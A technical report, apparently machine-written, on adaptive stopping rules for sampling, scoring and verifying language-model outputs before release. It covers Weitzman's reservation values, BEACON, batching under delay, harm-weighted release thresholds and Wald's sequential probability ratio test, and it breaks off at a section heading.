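# Adaptive stopping rules for sampling and checking AI model outputs before release

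## The decision to release an output

An adaptive stopping rule is a procedure for deciding, as evidence comes in, when to stop collecting it. In systems built on large language models, the evidence consists of outputs and their scores. A language model generates text by random sampling, so the same prompt can produce a correct answer on one run and a wrong or harmful one on the next. Many systems therefore generate several outputs before returning any. A stopping rule uses the outputs and scores so far to determine whether to generate or check again, release an output, or return nothing. Most of the theory predates language models. It comes from the sequential tests that the statistician Abraham Wald devised in the 1940s and the economist Martin Weitzman's work in the 1970s on search when inspecting each option takes time or money.

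*When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (Cho and Sun, 2026) describes a general form of the loop. At step t, the model produces a candidate C_t, and a scorer (anything that rates an output) gives it a number S_t. The system uses the whole history of candidates and scores to decide whether to release the current candidate or generate another. If it reaches a maximum number of steps without a release, it abstains, either returning no output or handing the case to a person. A separate variable, Y_t, represents whether C_t is correct, and the system never observes it. In a programming task, S_t might be the share of visible tests that a program passes, while Y_t depends on a full hidden test suite. Most of the difficulty in the subject comes from the gap between S_t and Y_t.

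OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes a loop of this kind in a commercial system, where classifiers score text about cybersecurity and biology while the model is still generating it. In higher-risk cases, a suspicious score can pause generation while a larger reasoning model checks the conversation, and the system withholds the output if that model classifies it as disallowed. The loop adapts only the amount of checking, since it never draws a second output.

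### Samples, scorers and verifiers

A sample is one complete output that the model generates for a prompt. The simplest way to use several samples is best-of-N, in which the system draws N samples, scores each one, and returns the one with the highest score. The scorer is often a reward model, a second model trained to predict which responses people prefer. Self-consistency needs no scorer, because the system extracts the final answer from each of several samples and returns the most frequent one. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (Qiu, Artola Velasco and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) describes this as estimating the mode of the model's answer distribution, which is the answer the model is most likely to give. Self-consistency requires answers that a program can compare, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters, so it suits arithmetic better than essays.

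A verifier is a scorer that returns only pass or fail. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) distinguishes ranking, which picks the best of several candidates, from verification, which accepts or rejects each candidate on its own. Ranking alone always selects a candidate, even when all of them are bad, so a system that can abstain from releasing an output needs a verifier or a score with a threshold. Some verifiers, such as proof checkers, never pass a wrong output. Unit tests and AI judges sometimes do, which this report calls a false pass.

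A rule that releases any output scoring above a threshold needs calibrated scores. A score is calibrated if it matches the frequency of success, so that about 90% of outputs with a score of 0.9 are acceptable. Best-of-N does not need calibration because it uses only the order of the scores, which would stay the same if every score between 0 and 1 were squared. *Dear Algo* (2026), a paper on a search and recommendation system that uses an AI judge to rate relevance, points out that a judge's agreement with people does not calibrate its numeric scores.

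### What a rule can adapt

The number of samples is the obvious thing to vary. Suppose each sample for some prompt is correct with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that sample k+1 is the first correct one is (1 − p)^k · p, a formula that *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026) uses to divide a sampling budget among prompts. With p = 0.9, a second sample adds 9 percentage points to the chance of having a correct answer somewhere in the pile, and a third adds 0.9. A fixed N of 8 wastes nearly all of its compute on such a prompt. With p = 0.05, the same eight samples contain a correct answer only 34% of the time, and reaching 95% would take 59. With p = 0.001, each extra sample adds at most a tenth of a point, and the sensible thing may be to give up. (All of this assumes that the system can recognise the correct sample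 once it has one.)

Stroebl and colleagues found that difficulty was strongly bimodal in two sets of programming problems. Models solved the easy problems within a few attempts and had much more trouble with the rest.

Adapting the number of samples can save compute. *Interpretable Adaptive Sampling for LLM Test-Time Scaling* (Kashaniyan and Jannesari, 2026) sets a budget for each prompt from signals such as its length and apparent complexity. Compared with a fixed N of 8 and the same method for picking the answer, its controller used between 1.4% and 14.5% fewer samples on two mathematics benchmarks, though the largest saving came with a drop of 1.8 percentage points in accuracy. The main experiments fix the budget before generation starts, so the controller cannot respond to the samples. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) instead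 uses the samples' scores to decide when to stop, and matched the reward of best-of-N with 15–35% fewer generations on average. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but scores from actual samples plausibly carry more information than features of the prompt.

A system can also score the same output more than once, because AI judges are noisy. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two OpenAI models to compare the same pair of responses 50 times on each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the judge's own majority, but on many tasks the verdicts almost never varied, and on a few they were close to random. On average, 11 verdicts were enough for their majority to match the 50-verdict majority with 95% probability. The pairs were deliberately close in quality, so ordinary traffic should need fewer repeats. A fixed number of repeats has the same defect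 as a fixed N. The method in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) addresses this by sending the next query to the output with the largest ratio of score variance to number of queries so far.

Scoring an output repeatedly reduces random noise but not bias. One of Yagubyan's judges favoured whichever response came first on 21 of the 29 tasks, and repeating the comparisons in the same order would only confirm that preference. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) therefore measured repeatability separately from agreement with human ratings, using two small models that scored each response three times.

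Finally, a system can vary how many outputs it audits. An audit is a slower, more trustworthy check of some outputs, often by a person. It can settle a doubtful case before release or estimate how often the faster checks fail across all traffic. When estimating failure rates, the auditor must also decide when the estimate is good enough to stop. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) addresses the closely related problem of evaluating a model on test items, where testing ends once the performance estimate is precise enough for its intended use. That stopping decision can go wrong if the model changes during the evaluation.

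### What each decision costs

In June 2026, OpenAI listed GPT‑5.6 Sol at $30 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). At that price, a 2,000-token output cost 6 cents, and best-of-8 sampling, which generates eight outputs and keeps the best, cost 48 cents. Checking an output can take far less compute than generating it. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a small probe that reads the model's internal activations on all traffic and escalates suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier, using about 1% additional compute.

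Delay is a separate concern, and adaptive rules can increase it. Best-of-8 can draw all eight samples at the same time, whereas a rule that requires checking each sample before drawing the next must draw them one at a time. Drawing samples in small batches is a compromise between the two.

A release decision can be wrong in two ways. One is a false release, in which a harmful or wrong output is released. The harm depends heavily on the use: a bug in a throwaway script is a nuisance, but the same bug in security software may give an attacker a way in. The other error is withholding a good output. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI warned users of a later model that extra safety checks can slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity.

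With a price on each of these, the expected total cost of handling one prompt is

E[total cost] = c·E[N] + s·E[M] + a·E[A] + d·E[T] + L·P(false release) + W·P(good output withheld)

where N is the number of samples, M the number of scorings, A the number of audits and T the delay; c, s, a and d are the costs per unit of each; L is the loss from a false release and W the loss from withholding a good output. The expectations are there because an adaptive rule makes N, M, A and T random. A fixed rule chooses them once for all prompts.

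Once sampling and checking have ended, the decision to release affects only the last two terms. If q is the probability that the output is harmful or wrong, the expected loss is qL from releasing it and (1 − q)W from withholding it, so the system should release when q/(1 − q) is below W/L. The main difficulty in practice is knowing q. The rule is a version of the reject option, which *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces to work by Chow in 1970.

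### A running example

Take a verifier that passes 90% of acceptable outputs and 30% of harmful ones, and a model whose outputs are harmful 1% of the time. Out of 10,000 outputs, one per prompt:

| | Acceptable | Harmful | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verifier passes | 8,910 | 30 | 8,940 |
| Verifier rejects | 990 | 70 | 1,060 |
| Total | 9,900 | 100 | 10,000 |

By Bayes' rule, the probability that a passed output is harmful is

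P(harmful | pass) = (0.01 × 0.30) / (0.01 × 0.30 + 0.99 × 0.90) = 0.003 / 0.894 ≈ 0.34%.

So the verifier cuts the share of harmful outputs to about a third of what it was, but it blocks 990 acceptable outputs to stop 70 harmful ones. These numbers were chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, and a deployed filter has to reject far fewer outputs. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the paper behind Anthropic's system, reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on production traffic, compared with 10.6% for the verifier in the example.

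Ignoring the cost of running the verifier, the expected loss per prompt is 0.01L for releasing everything, 0.003L + 0.099W for releasing on a pass, and 0.99W for releasing nothing. Releasing on a pass has the lowest expected loss when L is between about 14 and 297 times W. Below that range, the verifier isn't worth using because the loss from its false alarms exceeds the harm it prevents. Above it, a single pass is too little evidence to justify a release, and the system needs a further check.

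Running the same verifier twice and requiring both runs to pass might reduce the share of harmful outputs released. If the verifier's errors on the two runs are independent, the harmful share falls to 0.11%, while the share of acceptable outputs withheld rises from 10% to 19%. If the verifier makes the same mistake every time it sees the same output, the second run doesn't change either share.

The 0.34% also depends on what share of outputs is harmful before checking. If 10% were harmful, 3.6% of the outputs that the same verifier let through would be harmful.

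### Four kinds of guarantee

Papers on stopping rules often promise near-optimal or error-controlled behaviour, and these promises concern quite different quantities.

Some rules guarantee a near-optimal score. Kalayci and colleagues measure their rule by its best score minus sampling cost, and bound how far this can fall below the result of an ideal rule that knows the distribution of scores in advance. Their measure includes the sampling cost from the cost formula but replaces the formula's two losses with the reward model's score. A rule can therefore meet the guarantee by quickly finding a persuasive falsehood, if the reward model gives that falsehood a high score.

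Stopping rules for self-consistency can guarantee agreement with the answer that more samples would have given. Qiu and colleagues describe one such rule, PPR-1v1, which keeps the probability of stopping on anything other than the model's most likely answer below a chosen δ. ASC, another popular rule, has a similar-looking confidence parameter, but it does not necessarily bound this error. PPR-1v1's guarantee does not cover whether the answer is correct. Suppose a model gives one particular wrong answer 60% of the time and the right answer 40% of the time. With δ = 0.05, PPR-1v1 returns the wrong answer at least 95% of the time, whereas a single sample would be wrong 60% of the time.

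A bound on false release for one prompt concerns whether the output is correct. For tasks that a given system cannot reliably solve, Cho and Sun require that the probability of releasing anything at any point in the run be at most α. It is important that the bound covers the whole run, because a bad candidate that gets many chances to pass will tend to pass eventually.

Users usually want to know the selective risk, which is the share of harmful or wrong outputs among those released. In the running example, the selective risk is 0.34%, while the chance that a harmful output passes is 30%, and bounding one does not bound the other. Cho and Sun derive the link between the per-task bound and the error rate among released outputs, which can be loose. Suppose α is 5%, the system releases an output on half of the tasks it can solve, and all of those outputs are correct. If 20% of tasks are beyond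 the system, up to 2.4% of released outputs are wrong. If 80% of tasks are beyond it, the 5% guarantee still holds, but up to 29% of released outputs can be wrong.

Other methods target selective risk directly by choosing a threshold on a calibration set of past outputs whose correctness is known. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a good ranking of answers by uncertainty does not determine where to set the threshold. Its guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets as well as future prompts, so one unlucky calibration set can still produce a threshold that is too lenient.

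An average error rate over all prompts can also hide a high error rate in a subgroup. If 90% of the released answers are to easy questions with a 5% error rate, and 10% are to hard ones with a 50% error rate, the overall rate is 9.5%. The system meets a 10% limit even though someone who asks only hard questions gets a wrong answer half the time. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) addresses this problem for hard questions.

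## When another sample is worth its cost

Suppose an output is worth exactly its score and each sample costs a fixed amount c. After drawing some outputs, the best of which scores z, the system has to decide whether to draw again. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) solves a more general version called Pandora's problem. Pandora has several closed boxes, each holding a reward drawn from a distribution she knows. She pays to open each box, can stop at any time, and keeps only the largest reward she has found. For a language model, opening a box means drawing and scoring one output. The boxes are all alike because every sample comes from the same model and prompt.

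### The reservation value

If the system draws one more sample and then stops, the new score v helps only if it beats z. The expected gain is therefore E[max(v − z, 0)], which shrinks as z rises. The reservation value t is the value of z at which this gain equals the cost of the sample:

E[max(v − t, 0)] = c

The optimal rule is to stop once a score reaches t. If the best score so far, z, is below t, drawing once more and then stopping beats stopping now, so the system should continue. If z is at or above t, the expected gain from the next draw is no more than its cost. The same is true of every later draw because the best score never falls, so no plan for further sampling beats stopping. This argument assumes that the system keeps its best output and that the cost and the score distribution stay the same. It also holds when the number of samples is limited.

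The threshold t is also the expected net payoff of the whole search. If each sample exceeds t with probability p, the rule takes 1/p draws on average, at an expected total cost of c/p. The final score exceeds t by E[max(v − t, 0)]/p on average, which also equals c/p, so subtracting the cost leaves t. *Batched Pandora's Box* (Dughmi, Kalayci and colleagues, 2026) gives this derivation for samples drawn in batches.

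If a verifier checks each sample, and a pass is worth R and a fail is worth nothing, the formula becomes t = R − c/p, where p is the chance that a sample passes. If each sample costs 6 cents and a pass is worth $1, t is 40 cents when p = 0.1 and −20 cents when p = 0.05. Weitzman's model includes a fallback reward that Pandora can collect without opening any boxes. Here, that reward is the value of abstaining. If abstaining is worth zero, the system should sample until something passes when p = 0.1 and should not sample at all when p = 0.05.

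Weitzman's rule also covers boxes that differ, such as samples from several models. Pandora opens the box with the highest reservation value first and stops once her best reward exceeds the reservation value of every closed box. In his example, a research department can develop two technologies but will use only one. Alpha costs 15 and saves either 100 or 55, with equal probability. Omega costs 20 and saves 240 with probability 0.2, and otherwise nothing. Without the delays and interest in the original example, alpha's expected net saving is 62.5 and omega's is 28. But their reservation values are 70 and 140, so the department should try omega first. If omega succeeds, the search ends, and if it fails, the department can still try alpha.

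The value of t depends only on how often rewards exceed it and by how much on average. Making the largest rewards larger raises t. If a model's bad outputs score below t, whether they are slightly bad or terrible doesn't affect the stopping point.

### An example with exponential scores

Suppose scores follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, so that a score exceeds x with probability e^(−x), and each sample costs 0.05. The expected gain from one more sample over a score of t is E[max(v − t, 0)] = e^(−t), which equals the cost of a sample at t = ln 20 ≈ 3.0. One sample in 20 exceeds this threshold, so the rule draws 20 samples on average. The final score averages 4.0 and sampling costs 1.0, for a net payoff of 3.0.

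With best-of-N, the expected best score is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. The Nth sample adds 1/N, which is at least the cost of a sample up to N = 20. Best-of-20 has an average score of 3.6, or 2.6 after subtracting the cost of all 20 samples.

Both methods draw 20 samples on average, but the adaptive rule's number varies from run to run. Half of its runs end within 14 draws, and about one in ten takes 45 or more. Best-of-N would need 30 samples to match the adaptive rule's average score of 4.0, so the adaptive rule uses a third fewer samples for equal quality. For exponential scores, the saving never gets much larger, approaching about 34% as samples become cheaper.

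### Learning the distribution while sampling

All of this assumes that the system knows the distribution of scores before it draws any samples, but it doesn't. Weitzman listed learning among the things his model leaves out. When the system has to learn the distribution, each score also helps it predict the next one. A first score of 2 could be a lucky draw from a poor distribution or an ordinary draw from a good one. Adam (1999), in *Learning while Searching for the Best Alternative*, showed that reservation values still give the optimal strategy for a large class of learning rules, though the values change as results come in.

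Because the distribution is unknown, Kalayci and colleagues use an optimistic estimate of t. Their algorithm, UCB Pandora's Box (UCB stands for upper confidence bound), estimates t from the scores so far, adds a margin for error, and stops only when the best score exceeds the total. The margin starts wide, which keeps the algorithm sampling, and narrows as scores accumulate. The margin must be anytime-valid, meaning that it holds at all steps simultaneously, because the algorithm checks it after each draw.

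For exponential scores with an unknown mean μ, t = μ ln(μ/c), so an upper bound on the mean gives an upper bound on t. Kalayci and colleagues prove that, while the bound holds, the expected shortfall against Weitzman's rule is at most of the order of the mean score, up to constants and logarithmic factors. This guarantee is weak in the example above, where the mean is 1 and the whole payoff is 3. With a permitted error rate of 5%, their margin on the mean stays at its cap of 50% for roughly the first 370 draws, so once the estimated mean settles near 1, the algorithm waits for a score of about 5.1 instead of 3.0. Such a score turns up about once in 160 draws, which together cost 8, more than the score is worth. The cap also undermines the proof for short runs, because after one draw the supposed upper bound is below the true mean 49% of the time.

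The version that they tested on language models works differently. Once it has a minimum number of samples, it goes through these steps after each draw:

1. It takes the exponential of every score and fits an exponential tail to the values above the median.
2. It computes a low and a high estimate of the scale of that tail, which move closer together as samples accumulate.
3. From the low estimate, it predicts κ, the score that only 1% of samples for this prompt would beat.
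4. It converts each score v into an acceptance rate, min(1, 2e^v/(e^v + e^κ)).
5. From the high estimate, it works out the distribution of acceptance rates and solves for the reservation value. It stops if the best output so far has reached that value.

Step 4 converts scores to acceptance rates because reward models use very different scales on different prompts, so a fixed cost of 0.05 would be trivial on one prompt and prohibitive on another. The fraction e^v/(e^v + e^κ) comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for the chance that someone prefers an output scoring v to one scoring κ. An output scoring κ or higher gets an acceptance rate of 1, an output one unit below κ gets 0.54, and an output two units below gets 0.24. The proof doesn't cover this version, which relies on a fitted tail and estimates κ from the same samples.

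Kalayci and colleagues tested the adaptive rule on 200 prompts, half from a set of general instructions and half from a set about helpfulness and harmlessness. They used four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and two reward models, generated 960 outputs for each combination in advance, and replayed them in 100 random orders. With the same average number of samples, the adaptive rule found the higher-scoring output in more than 54% of comparisons at most cost settings. The 15–35% saving comes from a variant in which the user sets a target acceptance rate instead of a cost. The saving was smallest for a target of 0.75 and largest for the strictest targets. "Equal quality" in these tests means an equal acceptance rate, as measured by the reward model.

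### BEACON

Wan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *BEACON*, take a Bayesian approach. They assume that the scores for a prompt follow a Normal distribution with unknown mean and variance, and they start from a prior that favours no particular values. The method needs three samples before it has a usable estimate. After that it tracks only the best score z, the estimated mean μ and a scale σ, which reflects both the spread of the scores and the remaining uncertainty. It continues as long as

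h((z − μ)/σ) > c/σ

The function h gives the highest cost, in units of σ, at which another draw is still worthwhile. It depends on how many samples the system has drawn and how many more it is allowed. BEACON computes h once, working backwards from the last permitted draw, and then looks up the values in a table. BEACON stops sooner when the best score is high relative to the mean, and continues longer when the spread is wide or the remaining budget is large.

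Low scores can also end the search. If three attempts at a simple proof of Fermat's Last Theorem all get similarly low scores, BEACON calculates that a fourth would add little and stops, just as it does after three good answers to "What is 2 + 2?". In both cases it returns the best of the three, because it can't abstain.

Wan and colleagues compared BEACON with best-of-32 on 120 competition mathematics problems. With one of their two reward models, the results were:

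| Model | Accuracy, best-of-32 | Accuracy, BEACON | Average samples, BEACON |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 33.4% | 32.8% | 15.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.2% | 54.0% | 6.5 |
| Grok-3-Mini | 95.5% | 94.8% | 5.0 |

BEACON's headline saving of up to 80% is close to the figure for Qwen. It isn't comparable with the 15–35% saving of Kalayci and colleagues, because they matched quality exactly, while BEACON loses a little accuracy here. A smaller fixed N would also have saved many of the 32 samples. But when Wan and colleagues gave best-of-N the same average number of samples as BEACON, BEACON still reached higher accuracy, so some of the benefit does come from adaptive stopping.

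The savings depend on c, which the user has to choose. In one calibration, raising c from 0.01 to 0.5 cut the average number of samples from 28.4 to 4.1 and accuracy from 54.2% to 47.8%. If a sample costs one cent, the default of 0.1 values one unit of reward-model score at ten cents. The theory does not determine whether that value is right.

BEACON also has a version for pass/fail scores, which updates its estimate of the pass rate after each sample. If every pass rate is equally likely beforehand, the estimated chance that the next sample passes after f failures and no passes is 1/(f + 2). When each output again costs 6 cents and a pass is worth $1, another sample is worth its cost until f reaches 15, so the system stops after 15 failures. If the pass rate were known to be 5% from the start, the system would not sample at all, because the expected gain of 5 cents is less than the cost.

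### Batches and delay

BEACON can also draw samples in batches to reduce the delay of drawing them one at a time. In a test with LLaMA, batches of four made it 2.3 times as fast and raised the average number of samples only from 15.8 to 17.2.

Dughmi and colleagues model the delay as a set-up cost for each batch. When the distribution is known, a batch has a reservation value defined as it is for a single sample, but with v as the best score in the batch and c as the cost of the whole batch. The optimal rule is to find the batch with the highest reservation value and repeat it until its best score exceeds that value. With one model, finding that batch only requires choosing its size, but when a batch can mix several models, even deciding whether any batch is worth drawing is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

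In the exponential example, suppose that each round of sampling carries an extra charge of 0.2 for delay, the price of four samples. The best batch size is then about 14. The table gives the net payoff of three ways of sampling, each with the best threshold for its case:

| | No charge for delay | 0.2 per round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One sample at a time | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| Repeated batches of 14 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
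| One batch of 20 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

Sampling one at a time goes from the best option to the worst. Sampling in batches of 14 stops after the first round 70% of the time, but it now beats plain best-of-20 by only 0.1.

A fixed charge is still a simplification, because the delay depends on how busy the server is. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, propose a rule that draws at most two batches and uses the time taken by the first to predict the time for the second. It replaces each score with its rank u, the share of the model's outputs for that prompt that would score lower. Ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the reward model's scale, so the expected improvement from a second batch of N outputs has a simple formula:

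N/(N + 1) − u + u^(N+1)/(N + 1)

The rule picks the batch size N with the largest expected improvement after costs, and stops if no N gives a positive value. Suppose each output costs 0.0003, each second of delay costs 0.002, and the best output so far has u = 0.95. A second batch of 50, which is close to the best size, adds 0.032 to the expected rank and costs 0.015 in outputs, leaving 0.017 before the cost of delay. If the second batch takes 5 seconds, like the first, the delay costs 0.010 and the batch is worth drawing. If each batch takes 15 seconds, the delay costs 0.030 and the system should stop.

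Ranks can also be used to calculate the most that any stopping rule could save. If the system knew every rank and drew one sample at a time, it would need on average (N + 1)/2 samples to match best-of-N. For best-of-40, that is 20.5 samples instead of 40, a saving of about 49%. In simulations with 24 combinations of model, reward model and prompt set, Jacobson and colleagues' rule saved 10.1% against best-of-40 when delay carried no penalty. The same rule with exact ranks saved 25.0%. So limiting the rule to two batches removes about half of the possible saving, and having to estimate the ranks removes more than half of the rest.

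The benefit of measuring delay depends on how a server's delay changes with batch size. The simulations tracked a weighted total of outputs and seconds of delay. When one second counted as much as 100 outputs and delay grew in proportion to batch size, the rule reduced this total by 28.2%, compared with 9.9% for a version that ignored the measured time. When delay didn't depend on batch size, neither version reduced the total, because one large batch was already the best choice. The delays were simulated, so the results provide little evidence about which case a real server resembles.

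### What the methods assume about scores

BEACON assumes Normal scores, while Kalayci and colleagues fit an exponential tail to the exponentials of the scores, which makes very high scores rarer than they would be under a Normal distribution. Jacobson and colleagues use the same tail fit but correct it with a model trained on outputs for other prompts. They also compared six ways of estimating the rank of the best output in a batch. With 30 samples, the tail fit overestimated the rank by 1.2 percentage points on average, and a Normal fit underestimated it by 1.4. A rule based on the tail fit will therefore tend to stop too early, and one based on the Normal fit too late. After correction, the typical error was 2.7 points for the tail fit and 2.9 for the Normal fit, so correcting the bias matters more than which fit is used.

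Neither shape suits pass/fail scores, or prompts on which the model either succeeds completely or fails. A low outlier can also inflate the spread of the Normal fit, which makes another draw look more attractive than it is. BEACON therefore replaces any score in the lowest 1% of its predicted range with the current mean when it updates its estimates. This is reasonable when searching for the best output, but if the scorer gives a harmful output an extremely low score, BEACON discards that warning.

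Ranks also omit how good an output is in absolute terms. An output that beats 99% of the alternatives has the same rank whether the model handles the prompt well or all its outputs for that prompt are dangerous. The acceptance rate in UCB Pandora's Box has a similar limitation, because κ is defined relative to the model's own outputs.

### Putting harm into the score

All three methods return the output with the highest score, and harm influences them only through that score. (If the scorer overrates some harmful outputs, a longer search is more likely to find one.) Weitzman's framework can take harm into account if v includes it. Let s be the score, q the probability that the output is harmful given everything the system knows about it, and L the loss from a false release in units of score. Then set

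v = s − Lq

and solve for t as before. The system stops when s exceeds t + Lq, so a riskier output needs a higher score.

As an illustration, take the exponential scores with a cost of 0.05 per sample, and add the verifier from the running example, where 1% of outputs are harmful. Let L be 100, let the verifier be free, and suppose that the score itself carries no information about harm. The 89.4% of outputs that pass have q = 0.34%, and the rest have q = 6.6%. The equation for t becomes

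0.894·e^(−(t + 0.34)) + 0.106·e^(−(t + 6.60)) = 0.05

which gives t ≈ 2.55. The system releases a passed output if its score is above 2.88 and a rejected one only above 9.15, which almost never happens. It still draws 20 samples on average. A rule that ignores harm appears to net 3.0, but 1% of its releases are harmful at a loss of 100 each, so its true payoff is 2.0.

Without the verifier, q would be 1% for every output. Then v would be s − 1 and t would fall from 3.0 to 2.0, but the system would still stop at a score of 3.0, exactly as if it had ignored harm. A loss that is the same for every output affects only the choice between releasing something and abstaining. With the verifier, t reaches zero when L is about 860. If L is higher than that and abstaining is worth zero, the system should abstain without sampling. If abstaining instead carries a loss of W, the system should abstain without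 sampling only when t is below −W. This rule minimises the average loss but does not limit the probability of a false release.

It also assumes that samples are independent and that 1% of outputs are harmful on every prompt. Suppose instead that the model always produces harmful outputs on 1% of prompts and never on the rest, while the verifier's errors remain independent. An output that passes is then harmful with probability 0.34% if it is the first sample, 14% if it follows two rejections, and 98% if it follows five. A system that keeps sampling until an output passes has to raise q after every rejection, and with L = 100 it should abstain long before the fifth rejection.

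## Wald's sequential test and evidence that survives repeated looks

When releasing a bad output is more than about 297 times as bad as withholding a good one, a single pass from the running example's verifier isn't enough evidence to release the output. The system can hold the output and score it again, but it then needs a rule for how many passes are enough and when to give up on an output that keeps failing.

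The usual rule grew out of weapons testing in the Second World War. QuantEcon's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* quotes Friedman's account of how the US Navy would compare two projectile designs by firing them in pairs, say 1,000 times, and counting how often each did better. A Navy captain, Garret Schuyler, objected that this could be wasteful, since an experienced officer might see the answer after a few hundred rounds. Friedman and his colleague W. Allen Wallis made some progress on a test that could stop early, then took the problem to Abraham Wald. Wald first suspected that such tests would be less powerful than the existing ones, but within two days he had found the opposite, as Wallis recalls in a passage that Conversable Economist's *Lessons from World War II Statisticians Survivorship Bias and Sequential Analysis* (2020) reprints. Inspectors of manufactured goods already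 had a simpler version. According to the encyclopedia article *Sequential Analysis*, Dodge and Romig designed schemes in 1929 in which inspectors checked more items from a batch only if the first ones were inconclusive.

### The running likelihood ratio

Wald set out his sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). It compares two hypotheses about where a series of observations comes from. For a release decision, let the null hypothesis be that the output is harmful and the alternative that it is acceptable, so that a release requires evidence against harm. (The hypotheses can concern other things too: Lee, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *CONSOL*, apply the test to the two most frequent answers in self-consistency.)

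After each score x, the test asks how probable that score is for an acceptable output, p₁(x), and for a harmful one, p₀(x). It multiplies together the ratios from all the scores so far:

Λ_n = p₁(x₁)/p₀(x₁) × p₁(x₂)/p₀(x₂) × … × p₁(x_n)/p₀(x_n)

This product is the likelihood ratio Λ. In the running example, the verifier passes 90% of acceptable outputs and 30% of harmful ones, so a pass multiplies Λ by 0.9/0.3 = 3 and a fail multiplies it by 0.1/0.7 = 1/7. A pass therefore adds 1.10 to log Λ and a fail subtracts 1.95. A fail counts for more because acceptable outputs rarely fail, while harmful ones pass fairly often.

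Let α be the chance of releasing a harmful output that the system can tolerate, and β the chance of withholding an acceptable one. The test releases the output once Λ reaches an upper threshold A, rejects it once Λ falls to a lower threshold B, and asks for another score in between. Wald's thresholds are

A = (1 − β)/α and B = β/(1 − α)

Any series of scores that ends with Λ at or above A is at least A times as probable for an acceptable output as for a harmful one. Summing over all such series shows that the chance of releasing an acceptable output is at least A times the chance of releasing a harmful one, so 1 − β ≥ Aα. The same argument at the lower threshold gives β ≤ B(1 − α). Wald's formulas come from treating both inequalities as equalities, which would be exact if Λ always ended precisely on a threshold.

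With α = 0.01 and β = 0.05, A is 95 and B is about 0.05, or 4.55 and −2.99 in logarithms. Four straight passes bring Λ to 81, which is not quite enough, and a fifth brings it to 243. Two straight fails bring it down to 1/49, and the test rejects the output. Mixed verdicts take longer:

| Fails so far | Passes needed for release | Passes at which the test rejects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5 | none |
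| 1 | 6 | none |
| 2 | 8 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 2 or fewer |
| 4 | 12 | 4 or fewer |

### How many scores the test needs

The average number of scores follows from Wald's identity, which *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003), a set of MIT lecture notes, proves. If a process adds up independent steps and stops at a time that depends only on the steps so far, the expected total equals the expected number of steps times the average step. At the end of a test, the logarithm of Λ is roughly ln A or ln B, so

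E[N] ≈ (P(release)·ln A + P(reject)·ln B) / (average change in ln Λ per score)

For an acceptable output, the average change is 0.9 × 1.10 − 0.1 × 1.95 = 0.79 and the numerator is 0.95 × 4.55 − 0.05 × 2.99 = 4.18. Dividing the numerator by the average change gives 5.3 scores. For a harmful output, the average change is −1.03 and the numerator is −2.91, which gives 2.8 scores.

These approximations are somewhat low. Working through every possible series of verdicts gives averages of 6.3 and 3.9, and error rates of 0.6% and 1.9% instead of 1% and 5%. The differences come from overshoot. Each verdict moves Λ by a factor of 3 or 7, so the test usually ends well past a threshold, with more evidence than the threshold requires and after more scores than the formula predicts.

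A test with a fixed number of scores needs 11 to meet the 1% and 5% targets, and it releases an output if at least 8 are passes. On average, the SPRT takes a little over half as many scores for acceptable outputs and about a third as many for harmful ones, although about 4% of acceptable outputs need more than 11. In the running example of 10,000 outputs, the SPRT withholds about 190 acceptable ones, compared with 990 for a single score. It releases fewer than one of the 100 harmful outputs on average, compared with 30 for a single score. The selective risk falls from 0.34% to 0.006%.

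In QuantEcon's simulation, the SPRT's error rates were also below their targets, at 1.2% and 2.2% against targets of 5% and 10%. Wald expected this, and wrote in his 1947 book that the approximate thresholds might require extra observations but would not appreciably raise the error rates. However, the thresholds don't strictly guarantee each target. Fischer and Ramdas (2024) note in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* that they only ensure that the two error rates add up to at most α + β, and that neither exceeds its target by more than a small factor. With α = 0.01 and β = 0.05, the false release rate could reach 1.05%. Setting A = 1/α and B = β prevents this but makes the test slightly longer.

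Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no test whose two error rates are no higher than the SPRT's needs fewer observations on average, whether the null hypothesis or the alternative is true. Such a test therefore can't use fewer scores than the SPRT on harmful outputs, on average, even if it uses more on acceptable ones.

The theorem compares tests at the SPRT's actual error rates, here 0.6% and 1.9%, so a test that needs fewer scores on average may still meet the looser targets of 1% and 5%. It also assumes that scores are independent draws from one distribution and that each of the two hypotheses specifies that distribution completely, so "acceptable" has to mean a pass rate of exactly 90% and "harmful" exactly 30%. An output that passes 64% of the time fits neither definition. The test needs about nine scores on average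 to decide on it, more than for an output of either kind, and releases it a little under half the time.

The probabilities p₀ and p₁ must come from testing the verifier on outputs whose status is known, and errors in them compound with each score. If no harmful output in that test received a certain score, the estimated ratio for that score is infinite, and observing it once forces a release. Saha and Ramdas (2024), in *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives*, describe tests that limit each ratio for this reason.

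### Repeat scores that share a mistake

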